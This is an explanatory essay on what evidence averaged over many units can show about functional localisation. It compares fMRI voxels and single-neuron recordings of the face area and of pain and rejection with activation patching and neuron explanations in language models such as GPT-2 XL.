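# Localising functions in brains and in neural networks: what evidence averaged over many units can show

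## What a voxel averages and what "the part responsible for X" claims

Functional localisation is the attempt to assign a function, such as recognising a face or recalling a fact, to a particular part of a system. Nineteenth-century neurologists did this by matching patients' symptoms to the sites of their brain damage. Since the early 1990s, researchers have relied heavily on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person performs a task. *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2008) counted more than 19,000 fMRI papers, about 43% of which set out to locate functions or map the anatomy of a cognitive task.

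Researchers who study artificial neural networks now make similar claims. They use attribution methods to score how much each component, such as a layer or a chosen set of units, contributes to the network's output. They then conclude from these scores, for example, that one component stores facts or that another tracks whether a statement is true.

In both fields, the evidence usually covers many units at once. A unit here is the smallest part considered, either a neuron in a brain or one activation value in an artificial network. An fMRI scan assigns a single value to each voxel, a block of tissue usually 1 to 4 mm on a side, and an attribution method often assigns a single score to thousands of units. Critics of fMRI argue that pooling on this scale rules out statements of the form "this is the part responsible for X". If they are right, much research on language models may have the same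 problem. Whether they are right depends largely on what the pooling discards and on what "responsible for" means.

### From blood oxygen to a map

When neurons in a region become more active, fresh blood brings in more oxygen than the tissue uses. *Autism spectrum disorder, functional MRI and MR spectroscopy* explains that oxygenated and deoxygenated blood have different magnetic properties. Tissue rich in oxygen therefore gives a stronger signal. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal is an indirect sign of neural activity and lags it by seconds.

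In the typical experiment that *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes, a person lies still in the scanner for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds, then lies still again. The scanner records a signal from about 150,000 voxels, each roughly the size of a grain of rice, and the researchers compare each voxel's signal during the task with its signal at rest. Many studies replace rest with a control task that should share everything with the main task except the process of interest. A study of reading, for example, might subtract the response to random letter strings from the response to words. This subtraction relies on the assumption, known as pure insertion, that an experimenter can add one mental process to a task without changing the others. Logothetis considers this assumption often untenable because brain responses are highly nonlinear, even when the psychological analysis is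 sound.

For most published maps, researchers also smooth the data, replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of that voxel and its neighbours to reduce noise. According to Logothetis, this often makes the effective voxel two to three times larger. They then warp each participant's brain to fit a common template and combine the results across people. Brain areas differ in size and position from person to person, so a single point on the template can correspond to different areas in different participants. The coloured patches on the finished map mark voxels where the difference between task and control passed a statistical threshold, so an uncoloured voxel may still have been active.

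### How many neurons a voxel holds

Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, write that human cortex has roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and that a typical voxel is 2 to 4 mm on a side. At that density, a 2 mm voxel (8 mm³) would hold about 400,000 neurons, and a 3 mm voxel (27 mm³) about 1.35 million.

Published densities vary too much for anyone to rely on these numbers. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, counted cell nuclei throughout one hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman's brain. They found about 17,700 neurons per milligram in prefrontal cortex and 58,200 in primary visual cortex. A milligram of tissue takes up a little less than a cubic millimetre, so a 3 mm voxel in this brain could hold from about half a million to more than one and a half million neurons. *Mammals Achieve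 Common Neural Coverage of Visual Scenes Using Distinct Sampling Behaviors* uses 150,000 per cubic millimetre for primary visual cortex. Vértes, Rittman and colleagues (2016), in *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*, give one to two million "neurons and other cells" for a voxel of about a cubic millimetre. But Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* reports that scientists who mapped a fragment of human cortex of about that volume found roughly 57,000 cells of all types.

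Logothetis gives inconsistent neuron densities within a single paper. He states an average of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, but also puts 5.5 million neurons in a 55 mm³ voxel, which is 100,000 per cubic millimetre. The higher figure matches the number of neurons he estimates through the full depth of cortex under one square millimetre of surface, which may explain the inconsistency.

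The shape of the cortex adds to the uncertainty about how many neurons a voxel contains. Cortex is a folded sheet about 2 to 4 mm thick, so a 3 mm voxel often includes some of the white matter beneath it, or cortex from both sides of a fold. An estimate of hundreds of thousands to a few million neurons per voxel is about as precise as the evidence allows, and it is precise enough for the argument about averaging.

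### What the average discards

To a first approximation, the value of a voxel is a weighted average of the activity of the units inside it:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $w_i$ is its weight in the average, and the weights sum to one. *Effects of Spatial Pattern Scale of Brain Activity* simulates fMRI in much this way, by averaging cortical activity within 3 mm voxels, but does not model the link between neurons and blood vessels.

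As an example, a voxel might contain four units of equal weight, each firing ten times a second in the control condition. Task A raises the rate of units 1 and 2, and task B raises the rate of units 3 and 4.

| Condition | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Voxel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Task A | 18 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Task B | 10 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
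| A minus B | +8 | +8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

Compared with the control condition, both tasks raise the voxel by 4. A researcher might conclude that A and B engage the same tissue, which is true of the voxel as a whole, although no single unit in it is engaged by both tasks. If the researcher subtracts B from A instead, the units' opposite changes cancel and the voxel shows no difference between the tasks, even though the activity of each of the four units distinguishes them perfectly. A third task that raised every unit to 14 would also give a voxel value of 14. In general, an average over $n$ units gives one equation in $n$ unknowns, so the pattern can vary in $n-1$ independent directions without changing the average.

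Smoothing and group averaging do not alter this logic. A weighted average of weighted averages is itself a weighted average, only over more units.

But the example depends on equal weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, task A gives 15.6 and task B gives 12.4, so the voxel's average differs between the tasks. Real voxels rarely sample their contents evenly, so some information about fine patterns can remain in the average.

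How much detail a voxel loses depends on how the brain arranges its neurons. In many areas, neurons with similar responses cluster in columns 200 to 500 micrometres across, as Weldon and Olman note. A 3 mm voxel will therefore largely average out a property that changes from column to column, but not one that stays constant over a centimetre. For example, Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, used ultrasound voxels of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 mm to image the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in eye movements, in two monkeys. Small neighbouring patches responded most to different directions of movement, with abrupt changes between them. An fMRI voxel of ordinary size would pool several such patches.

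Selectivity may have disappeared in this way in a study of zebra finches. Electrode recordings had found neurons in a secondary auditory area that respond selectively to the bird's own song. When Boumans, Gobes and colleagues scanned that area and its neighbours, they found no difference in the BOLD response between the bird's own song, another bird's song and synthetic sounds (*Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain*, 2008). Averaging over mixed neurons would produce this result, but so might low statistical power, since the study had only five birds, all under anaesthesia.

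### Limits that finer scanning would not cure

Smaller voxels reduce the mixing. The strongest scanners can reach voxels 0.8 mm on a side, which hold about 26,000 neurons each at a density of 50,000 per cubic millimetre. Weldon and Olman list studies that have used such scanners to pick out individual columns and cortical layers in living people. They also warn that veins carry the signal towards the surface of the cortex, and that blurring during acquisition can enlarge the effective voxel by up to half in some dimensions.

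Logothetis raises another objection, which using smaller voxels would not resolve. The formula above treats $a_i$ as neural activity, but the scanner records changes in blood that follow from the tissue's energy use, and several different kinds of activity use energy.

Inhibition is one of them. Some neurons excite their targets and others suppress them, and both processes use energy. Logothetis cites an experiment on the lateral superior olive, a structure in the cat's brainstem that receives excitation from the ear on its own side and inhibition from the opposite ear. The experimenters deafened one ear and played a tone to the other, so the olive on the deafened side received only inhibition, and its energy use rose. But studies of human motor and visual cortex found that inhibition went with a weaker signal. Without knowing the local circuit, a researcher cannot tell whether a brighter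 voxel means more output or less. In monkeys, Logothetis and his co-workers recorded undiminished blood responses at sites where neurons had stopped firing but still received input.

The signal may also fail to distinguish processing from modulation, meaning changes in attention or arousal that adjust the sensitivity of large populations of neurons. After watching something drift in one direction, people see a stationary object drift the other way. An early fMRI study found a raised response during this illusion in V5, also called MT, a visual area that responds to motion. This was interpreted as a sign of neurons selective for direction. But illusory movement also attracts attention, and when a later study held participants' attention constant with a second task, the response was no longer raised. Human V5 probably does contain neurons selective for direction, since electrode recordings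 have found them in monkeys, but this fMRI result was not evidence of them.

Logothetis (2012) writes in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that "the limitations have neural origins". He still values fMRI as a source of hypotheses that other methods must then test, and he takes it as established that many brain systems have a modular organisation.

### Four meanings of "responsible for"

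The other methods a researcher needs depend on the claim. "This part is responsible for X" can mean that the part carries information about X, that X depends on the part, that changing the part changes X, or that the part serves X and little else.

An information claim needs a decoder, which is a statistical model that predicts X from activity in the part. The researcher fits the decoder to some trials and tests it on others. In work on artificial networks, the usual decoder is a simple classifier called a probe. Griggs and colleagues predicted which of eight directions a monkey was about to look in from the ultrasound image alone. They were right on 59.6% of trials in one animal's example session and 54.1% in the other's, while guessing would be right on 12.5%. This is strong evidence that the imaged tissue carries the information, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses it.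 An ordinary activation map supports a weaker information claim, that average activity in a voxel differs between two conditions.

To show that X depends on a part, researchers have to remove or disable the part and find that X fails. They also have to show that removing other parts of similar size does less harm, because damage almost anywhere can impair a difficult task. If X survives, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may be able to do the same job (redundancy). fMRI measures the brain without intervening on it, so it cannot establish dependence on its own.

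Testing a claim about control requires an intervention with a predicted outcome. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed the weights of a single layer of a language model so that it would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They also checked that such edits held when they reworded the question. A successful edit shows that changing the layer can change the answer, but the layer might have contributed little to the answer before the edit.

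Specificity is the most demanding of the four, because it concerns everything the part does not do. Researchers have to test other functions, and can draw conclusions only about the ones they tested. Meng and colleagues checked whether editing a fact about one subject disturbed related facts. For example, after changing the Eiffel Tower's location in the model, one would ask about the Louvre. This test measures how specific the edit is, but does not show that the edited layer handles only facts. In brain imaging, reverse inference concludes from activity in a region that a particular mental process took place, and it is reliable only to the extent that the region is specific to that process.

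Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another, even where no averaging is involved. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each neuron in a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested such descriptions by checking whether the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the described concept, and whether it plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. Each description concerned a single neuron, so averaging cannot explain these failures.

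### The parts of a language model, and a comparison of scale

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers and updates that list in 48 successive steps, or layers. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the list for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

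Each layer adds an attention contribution $a$ and an MLP contribution $m$ to a running sum that researchers call the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes its own weighting over the current and earlier tokens and uses it to copy information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It expands the token's 1,600 numbers into 6,400, passes these through a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 1,600. Each of the 6,400 intermediate values is an MLP neuron.

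Because a network is a computer program, an experimenter can change any of these values exactly. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and measures what happens to the output. Activation patching copies a component's activations from one run of the model into another. The version that Meng and colleagues use has three runs. In the clean run the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenters store every activation. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model usually loses the answer. The last run repeats the corrupted one, but puts a stored clean activation back at one chosen place. They score that place by its indirect effect,

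$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\text{clean}}[o] - P_{*}[o]$$

where $P_{*}[o]$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,\text{clean}}[o]$ is its probability after the restoration. Ablation bears on whether the output depends on a component. Restoring a clean activation asks something else: whether that component is enough to bring the answer back when the input is damaged.

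Restoring the MLP output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 MLP neurons of the model, or 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. A ten-layer window therefore covers 64,000 neurons, not far from the roughly 50,000 in a cubic millimetre of cortex. The practice continues in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which restores windows of ten MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

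A voxel reduces its neurons to one weighted sum, whereas a layer's MLP output consists of 1,600 different weighted sums of its 6,400 neurons. Patching restores each of these sums exactly, so opposite changes do not cancel before the intervention. But the experiment still gives a single score for the whole window, so it does not show which of the 64,000 neurons mattered. The window is also a much larger share of its system than a voxel is. Ten of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers contain about a fifth of its MLP neurons, while a cubic millimetre is about a millionth of a human brain.

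## The face area, checked with electrodes

Researchers have tested few localisation claims at as fine a scale as the one about the fusiform face area (FFA), a patch of cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe. They first identified the area with fMRI, and have since recorded from single cells there in people and in similar regions in monkeys.

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, scanned 15 people while they looked at faces and common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge of cortex, was significantly more active for faces. That difference has many possible explanations, since faces are also human, alive and good at catching attention. So Kanwisher and colleagues used it only to locate the region in each person's brain, then ran further tests there. The region responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than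 to houses or hands. Locating the region separately in each person also avoided the blurring that comes from averaging different brains on a template.

The data supported the information claim that average activity in the region distinguishes faces from several other things. The paper's subtitle made a stronger claim, about specificity, by calling the region a module "specialized for face perception". A higher average for faces does not establish specificity, because it could come from tissue in which nearly every cell prefers faces or from a mixture in which face cells merely outnumber the rest.

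### Smaller voxels, and a correction

Reports that the FFA also responded strongly to bodies raised an early doubt about whether it was selective for faces. In 2005, *Separate face and body selectivity on the fusiform gyrus* described scans with voxels of about 39 mm³ and then with voxels a tenth of that volume. The scans identified a body-selective area on the same gyrus, separate from the face-selective one. When two such areas lie close together, a large voxel can easily cover part of each.

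Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress (2006), in *High-resolution imaging reveals highly selective nonface clusters in the fusiform face area*, reported that the FFA contains small subregions highly selective for faces, interleaved with others highly selective for different kinds of object. If so, the area's preference for faces was an average over tissue with several different preferences, and the area looked like a single module because the voxels were too coarse to separate them.

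Critics, including Kanwisher, objected that the analysis could have produced such clusters from noise, because it labelled each voxel by the category that drove it most and then measured the strength of that preference in the same data. Suppose a voxel responds equally to four categories, and its four measured responses differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the largest of the four will be 1.03 above the true value and the other three will be 0.34 below it, so the voxel will seem to prefer one category by nearly 1.4 standard deviations. Assigning the labels with one half of the data and measuring the preference in the other half avoids this problem, because a spurious preference averages out to zero in the second half.

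Grill-Spector and colleagues published a correction in 2007, reporting that the strong selectivity for non-face objects did not hold up with independent data. In *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity in the fusiform face area* (2012), McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues summarised the high-resolution work as showing a reliable selective response only to faces, then ran the split-half test themselves. They used a 7-tesla scanner and voxels 1.25 mm on a side, each holding about 100,000 neurons at the density Weldon and Olman give.

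In one half of the data, 46% of the voxels in the FFA responded most to faces, 24% to animals, 12% to cars and 13% to planes. In the other half, the voxels from the face group still preferred faces. Those from the animal group responded about equally to animals and faces, and more to both than to vehicles. Those from the car and plane groups showed no reliable preference. So Grill-Spector and colleagues were right that the FFA is not uniform, but its face-selective voxels are separated mostly by tissue with weak or no preferences, not by clusters devoted to other objects.

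McGugin and colleagues recruited their 25 participants to vary in how much they knew about cars. People who were better at telling cars apart had stronger responses to cars, relative to animals, even in the most face-selective voxels, which fits the modular view less well. Blurring from neighbouring tissue is a poor explanation, because the effect was strongest near the peak of face selectivity and had disappeared 8 to 10 mm away. The FFA might therefore support skilled discrimination among similar-looking things, including faces, which almost everyone has practised telling apart. But a voxel of 100,000 neurons can contain some cells that respond to faces and others that respond to cars, so the result does not show that the same cells respond to both.

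### Recording from the cells

Macaques have several small regions, known as face patches, that respond more to faces than to objects in fMRI. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, used scans of two macaques to find the largest of these patches and lowered electrodes into it. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 97% were strongly face selective. The figure would have been much lower if the patch had contained a mixture of neurons specialised for different things, with only a modest majority specialised for faces.

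"Face selective" has a particular meaning here. Experimenters usually score a cell by comparing its mean response $R$ to faces and to other objects:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{R_{\text{faces}} - R_{\text{objects}}}{R_{\text{faces}} + R_{\text{objects}}}$$

The usual threshold is one third, which a cell reaches when it responds twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. A cell can therefore pass and still respond to a clock or an apple half as strongly as to a face. In *Audiovisual integration in macaque face patch neurons*, Khandhadia, Murphy and colleagues (2021) applied the threshold to 295 cells in two other patches. They found that 84.1% passed it in either direction, responding at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects, or the reverse.

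Human recordings are rarer and come from patients with epilepsy, in whom surgeons implant fine wires to find where seizures start. *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal the Selectivity of a Human Face Area* (2021) reported that most of the visually responsive neurons in an fMRI-defined face region were strongly selective for faces. In *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron* (2025), Laurent, Jacques and colleagues reported that 51 of 52 visually responsive neurons in one patient's FFA distinguished faces from objects. Under a stricter statistical threshold, 45 did, and 40 of those fired more to faces.

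In a second patient, Laurent and colleagues' wires were nearer the midline, in a part of the same gyrus where fMRI shows a weaker response to faces than to objects. Of 127 visually responsive neurons, 99 passed the stricter threshold, and 95 of those fired less to faces. About a third of the 95 showed no general response to the stream of pictures, so faces seem to have pushed their firing below its resting level. Two patients are few, but in both, the direction of the fMRI response matched the direction of change in most cells, which is reassuring given Logothetis's warning about inhibition. The result also means that an area that looks dark on a face map can contain many cells that carry information about faces.

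Quian Quiroga, Boscaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex*, found a more mixed population. They recorded 78 units in five patients, each a single neuron or a small group that the electrode could not separate. Of the 43 units that responded to the pictures, 19 responded only to faces, 7 only to places and 17 to both. These numbers are not directly comparable with Laurent and colleagues' 51 out of 52, because the two studies counted different things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether a unit's firing changed from its baseline when a face appeared, so a unit could count as responding to both faces and places. Laurent and colleagues tested whether it fired differently to faces and to objects. The electrodes in the five patients also lay at varying distances from the peak of the fMRI response.

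Units that responded did not, on average, respond more strongly to faces than to places. More units responded to faces, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues attribute the region's fMRI preference for faces to this difference in numbers. Broadly tuned cells that each responded somewhat more to faces would have produced the same fMRI preference, so electrodes were needed to distinguish the two cases.

### Whose face it is

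Detecting a face is easier than recognising whose it is, and fMRI and single-cell recordings give different results for recognition. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) applied multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) to both kinds of data from macaque face patches. MVPA trains a decoder on the pattern of values across many voxels instead of on their mean. The direction a face was pointing was easier to decode from the voxels than its identity, even though the cells carried information about identity. In a passage that Discover quoted, they concluded that success "depends strongly on the particular spatial organization of the variable being decoded".

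A little algebra shows how strongly. Let $d_i$ be the difference between cell $i$'s responses to two people's faces. Suppose these differences average zero across the cells of a voxel and have standard deviation $\sigma$, and that any two cells' differences have correlation $\rho$. For $n$ cells with equal weights, the difference in the voxel's value then has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

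In a voxel of 400,000 neurons with no clustering ($\rho = 0$), the typical difference between the two faces shrinks to 0.0016σ, too small to detect through scanner noise. With a correlation of only 0.01 it is 0.1σ, more than sixty times larger. A voxel's signal can therefore differ between the faces even if cells with similar preferences are grouped only slightly more often than chance. Without that clustering, a decoder trained on voxels may fail even where every cell distinguishes the two faces. A long dispute over decoding line orientation from visual cortex concerns the same issue.

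Yet a face's identity can sometimes be decoded from human voxels. Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, showed 17 Israeli participants eight photographs each of the politicians Benjamin Netanyahu and Shimon Peres. In each face-selective region they took the 20 most selective adjoining voxels, a volume of 160 mm³ that would hold about eight million neurons. Average activity in response to the two men's faces did not differ significantly in any region. In the right FFA, a decoder trained on the pattern across the 20 voxels distinguished the two men better than chance, and it did so in 15 of the 16 participants whose right FFA the researchers could locate.

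A decoder might tell photographs of different men apart by brightness or framing. Axelrod and Yovel therefore matched the pictures for luminance and checked that images of different men were no less alike, pixel by pixel, than images of the same man. They also showed participants two kinds of cup. The cup images differed measurably, but responses in the right FFA did not reliably distinguish them. Three and a half years later, five of the participants returned to view pictures of Leonardo DiCaprio and Brad Pitt. The decoder was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

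Sixty per cent accuracy on a choice between two people is a small effect, though it appeared in every returning participant. It shows that averaging over a very large number of cells preserves some information about whose face it is. Some of that information may concern what participants knew about the two men rather than how the men looked. For comparison, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used their 43 responsive units to identify which of 60 pictures a patient was seeing, and were correct on 22% of trials, against under 2% by chance. Each picture was a single photograph, so part of that success may reflect details of the image.

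Axelrod and Yovel also tested a face-selective region further forward in the temporal lobe, where the decoder performed at chance. In macaques, cells in the most anterior face patch, which may be the counterpart of this human region, represent individual identities clearly. Axelrod and Yovel did not conclude from their null result that the human region doesn't process identity, citing the weak signal that scanners get from that part of the brain. The macaque comparison by Dubois and his co-workers adds another reason for caution, because even a better signal might not help if the identity cells are scattered.

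### A bundle of wires inside one voxel

All these comparisons used cell recordings and scans made at different times. A group at the US National Institute of Mental Health has done both at once. They implanted bundles of 32 or 64 microwires in five macaques, with the tips spread through about one cubic millimetre of a face patch, roughly the volume of a single fMRI voxel. Interference from a running scanner hides the tiny voltages of neurons, so they left gaps of 1.2 seconds between successive brain images and counted spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) in the gaps. They recorded 157 neurons, 79 from a patch called AF in three of the animals and 78 from another, AM, in the other two. The monkeys sat in the dark and had no task.

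Zaldivar, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide functional connectivity of face patch neurons during rest*, used these recordings to study how similar neighbouring neurons were. They correlated each neuron's slow changes in firing with the fMRI signal of every voxel in the brain, which gave one map per neuron. The maps of neighbouring cells covered much the same areas, mainly other face patches and nearby visual cortex. But many pairs had opposite signs, so one cell's firing rose with activity in those areas while its neighbour's fell. A single underlying pattern accounted for 41% of the variation among maps in AF and 38% in AM, which is a lot for one pattern but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

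The resemblance also depends on what the animal is doing. In earlier experiments with natural films, which Zaldivar and colleagues cite, neighbouring cells in face patches often had very different maps. Even at rest, the cells' firing tended to correlate with activity in the thalamus's visual relay and in brainstem centres that regulate arousal in the opposite direction from its correlation with most of the cortex. A map computed from the fMRI signal at the recording site did not show this reversal.

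Four years later, the group asked which of the same 157 cells the local fMRI signal follows. In *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues (2026) found that the firing of 73 cells (46.5%) rose and fell with the signal, with a correlation above 0.2. Another 47 (29.9%) fired less when the signal rose, with a correlation below −0.2. The remaining 37 had little relation to it. Pairs with one positively and one negatively correlated cell had an average correlation of −0.56 with each other, so the two sets were not merely noisy recordings of the same activity.

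The split followed cell type. Some inhibitory interneurons, which act on nearby cells, produce unusually brief spikes, while excitatory cells, including those that signal to distant areas, mostly produce broader ones. Zaldivar and colleagues sorted the neurons by spike shape, without looking at their relation to the fMRI signal. They then compared each group's brain-wide map with the local voxel's map, using a score that runs from 1 for the same spatial pattern to −1 for the same pattern reversed.

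| Group, by spike shape | Cells | Relation to the local fMRI signal | Match with the voxel's cortical map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, type 1 (probably inhibitory) | 12 | all positive | 0.88 |
| Narrow, type 2 (probably inhibitory) | 20 | all positive | 0.57 |
| Broad (probably mostly excitatory) | 125 | about half positive, half negative | 0.80 for the positive cells, −0.81 for the negative |

All 32 narrow-spiking cells fired more when the signal rose, while the broad-spiking cells, which were the majority, split almost evenly between firing more and firing less. If a voxel's signal rises at rest, a researcher therefore cannot infer that its excitatory cells are sending more output to the rest of the brain, since about half of them are probably firing less. This resembles the worked example with four units, in which opposite changes cancel.

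Spike shape is an indirect guide to cell type, and a correlation does not show that the interneurons produce the signal. Each animal also contributed only 13 to 44 neurons, out of the tens of thousands in a cubic millimetre. The result does not apply directly to a face localiser, because when pictures drive the cells strongly, most of them can change their firing together, as they did in the patients of Laurent and colleagues. The warning applies most directly to resting-state studies, which infer networks from spontaneous activity and often assume that this activity reflects signals passing between areas.

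### Which claims the cells could confirm

Electrode recordings gave good support to the claim about information. Cells in the FFA and in the macaque patches distinguish faces from objects, as the voxels had suggested, and usually in the same direction. A positive voxel result about the identity of a face is informative, but a negative one is nearly worthless unless we know how the relevant cells are arranged.

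Recording from cells, like scanning them, only observes their activity, so it cannot show whether face perception depends on the region or can be controlled through it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues cite other evidence that the region matters, from patients with local brain damage who lost the ability to recognise faces specifically, and from experiments in which electrical stimulation of the region altered what patients perceived in a face. Damage and stimulation both act on many cells at once, so they support a claim about the region but do not show which of its cells are responsible.

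The evidence supports a narrower kind of specificity than the word "module" suggests. Single cells do prefer faces to other categories of picture, and in the patch that Tsao and colleagues recorded, almost all of them did. But the human area's responses to other objects vary with skill, as the car experts show, and nobody had measured whether the same neurons were involved. Khandhadia and colleagues tested the effect of sound by playing monkeys films of other monkeys calling, with and without the soundtrack. In AF, the sound affected 76% of 119 neurons, most often by strengthening their response to the picture. In AM, an analysis across all the calls found no neuron that the sound affected. When the experimenters replaced an animated monkey face with a disc that grew and shrank in time with the call, the influence of sound in AF nearly vanished, so these cells are still specialised for faces,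 but they aren't purely visual. A scan that compares responses to silent pictures of faces and objects would show AF and AM as the same kind of region.

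## Physical pain and social rejection in the same voxels

Researchers found that being hurt and being rejected activated the same brain regions, and concluded that the two experiences share a mechanism. This well-known claim about pain began with an overlap between responses, whereas the claim about the face area began with a difference between the responses to faces and to objects.

In *Does Rejection Hurt?*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) scanned people (13 college students, according to Scientific American) while they played Cyberball, a computer game of catch. The participants believed the other two players were people in other scanners, but a program controlled both. In the first scan they only watched, because the experimenters had told them a technical fault kept them from joining in. In the second they played normally. In the third, the other players threw them the ball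 seven times and then ignored them for about 45 throws.

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere, was more active during exclusion than during normal play. Earlier studies had linked this region to the unpleasantness of physical pain. The increase was larger in students who reported more distress afterwards, with a correlation of 0.88 at the strongest point. Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that social and physical pain "share a common neuroanatomical basis". In a later review, *The Neural Bases of Social Pain*, Eisenberger suggested that the system that keeps the young near their caregivers may have evolved to use the existing pain signal.

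Eisenberger and colleagues did not test physical pain in their participants, so the overlap was with published results from other people's brains. With 13 participants, a correlation had to reach about 0.7 to pass the significance threshold, so any that passed would look strong. They thought the dACC was unlikely to be responding to attention instead of distress, partly because it was also more active when participants watched than when they played, although playing demands more attention. They treated watching as a mild form of exclusion, but did not ask participants how distressing it was.

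Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011), in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain*, tested both experiences in the same 40 people, who had all recently gone through an unwanted break-up. In some trials, participants looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected, or looked at a photograph of a friend and thought about a good experience. In others, they felt painful heat or mild warmth on the forearm. According to NEJM Clinician, they rated rejection and painful heat as about equally distressing. Both activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which process the sensory side of pain. The finding extended the claim of a shared system from the distress of pain to its bodily sensation.

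Pooled analyses differ on how reliably rejection activates the dACC. Bungert, Koppe and colleagues (2015), in *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, cite one that found activity in a lower part of the cingulate instead. Another, covering 33 studies, found that the most reliable response was in the dACC.

### How separate cells can produce an overlap

As in the earlier example with four units, heat and rejection could raise a voxel's average equally even if no neuron in it responded to both.

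But the mixture of cells may vary from place to place. In the first row of the table below, voxel A has more pain cells than rejection cells, and voxel B has the reverse. Each experience raises firing by 0.2 spikes a second when averaged across both voxels, but the pattern across the voxels differs between the two experiences, and a decoder could use that difference to tell them apart. The second row gives the same voxel values without any specialised cells.

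| Cells in each voxel | A, heat | A, rejection | B, heat | B, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: 3% respond to one experience and 1% to the other, each by 10 spikes a second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shared: the same 4% respond to both, by 7.5 spikes a second to one and 2.5 to the other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Therefore, neither an overlap in average activity nor a difference in voxel patterns can show whether two experiences use the same neurons.

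### Separate patterns inside the overlap

Some of the researchers behind the 2011 study later reversed their interpretation of it. In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014) combined data from the original 40 participants with data from 20 more people, leaving 59 after one person's data were lost. They found the same overlap in average activity, then trained decoders on patterns across voxels. Each decoder was tested on choosing between two brain maps from a person whose data were not used to train it, so guessing would be right half the time.

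| Decoder | Heat or warmth | Former partner or friend |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, voxels across the brain | 92% | 59% |
| Rejection, voxels across the brain | 59% | 80% |
| Pain, part of the dACC only | 85% | about 50% |
| Rejection, part of the dACC only | about 50% | 71% |

Each decoder worked for its own experience, but its accuracy on the other was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Woo and colleagues argue that this rules out explanations based on a single process such as salience, the tendency of important events to attract attention. If both patterns only tracked salience, the more salient experience should have produced a stronger response in both, but heat produced the stronger response in one and rejection in the other.

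This argument does not rule out a common process operating alongside two separate ones. Woo and colleagues trained the decoders in the first two rows to separate each experience from everything else, including the other experience, which makes the decoders less likely to use anything the two share. They trained the dACC decoders only to separate pain from warmth, or rejection from seeing a friend's photograph, which is a fairer test of sharing. But they had chosen that part of the dACC because it separated the two experiences in the same data, so its accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

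They also found no reliable correlation between the heat and rejection patterns within the dACC, the anterior insula or the two sensory regions from 2011. Such a correlation is unaffected by an equal increase in all the voxels in a region. If a shared process raised activity evenly throughout the dACC, it would produce the original overlap and leave the correlation at zero.

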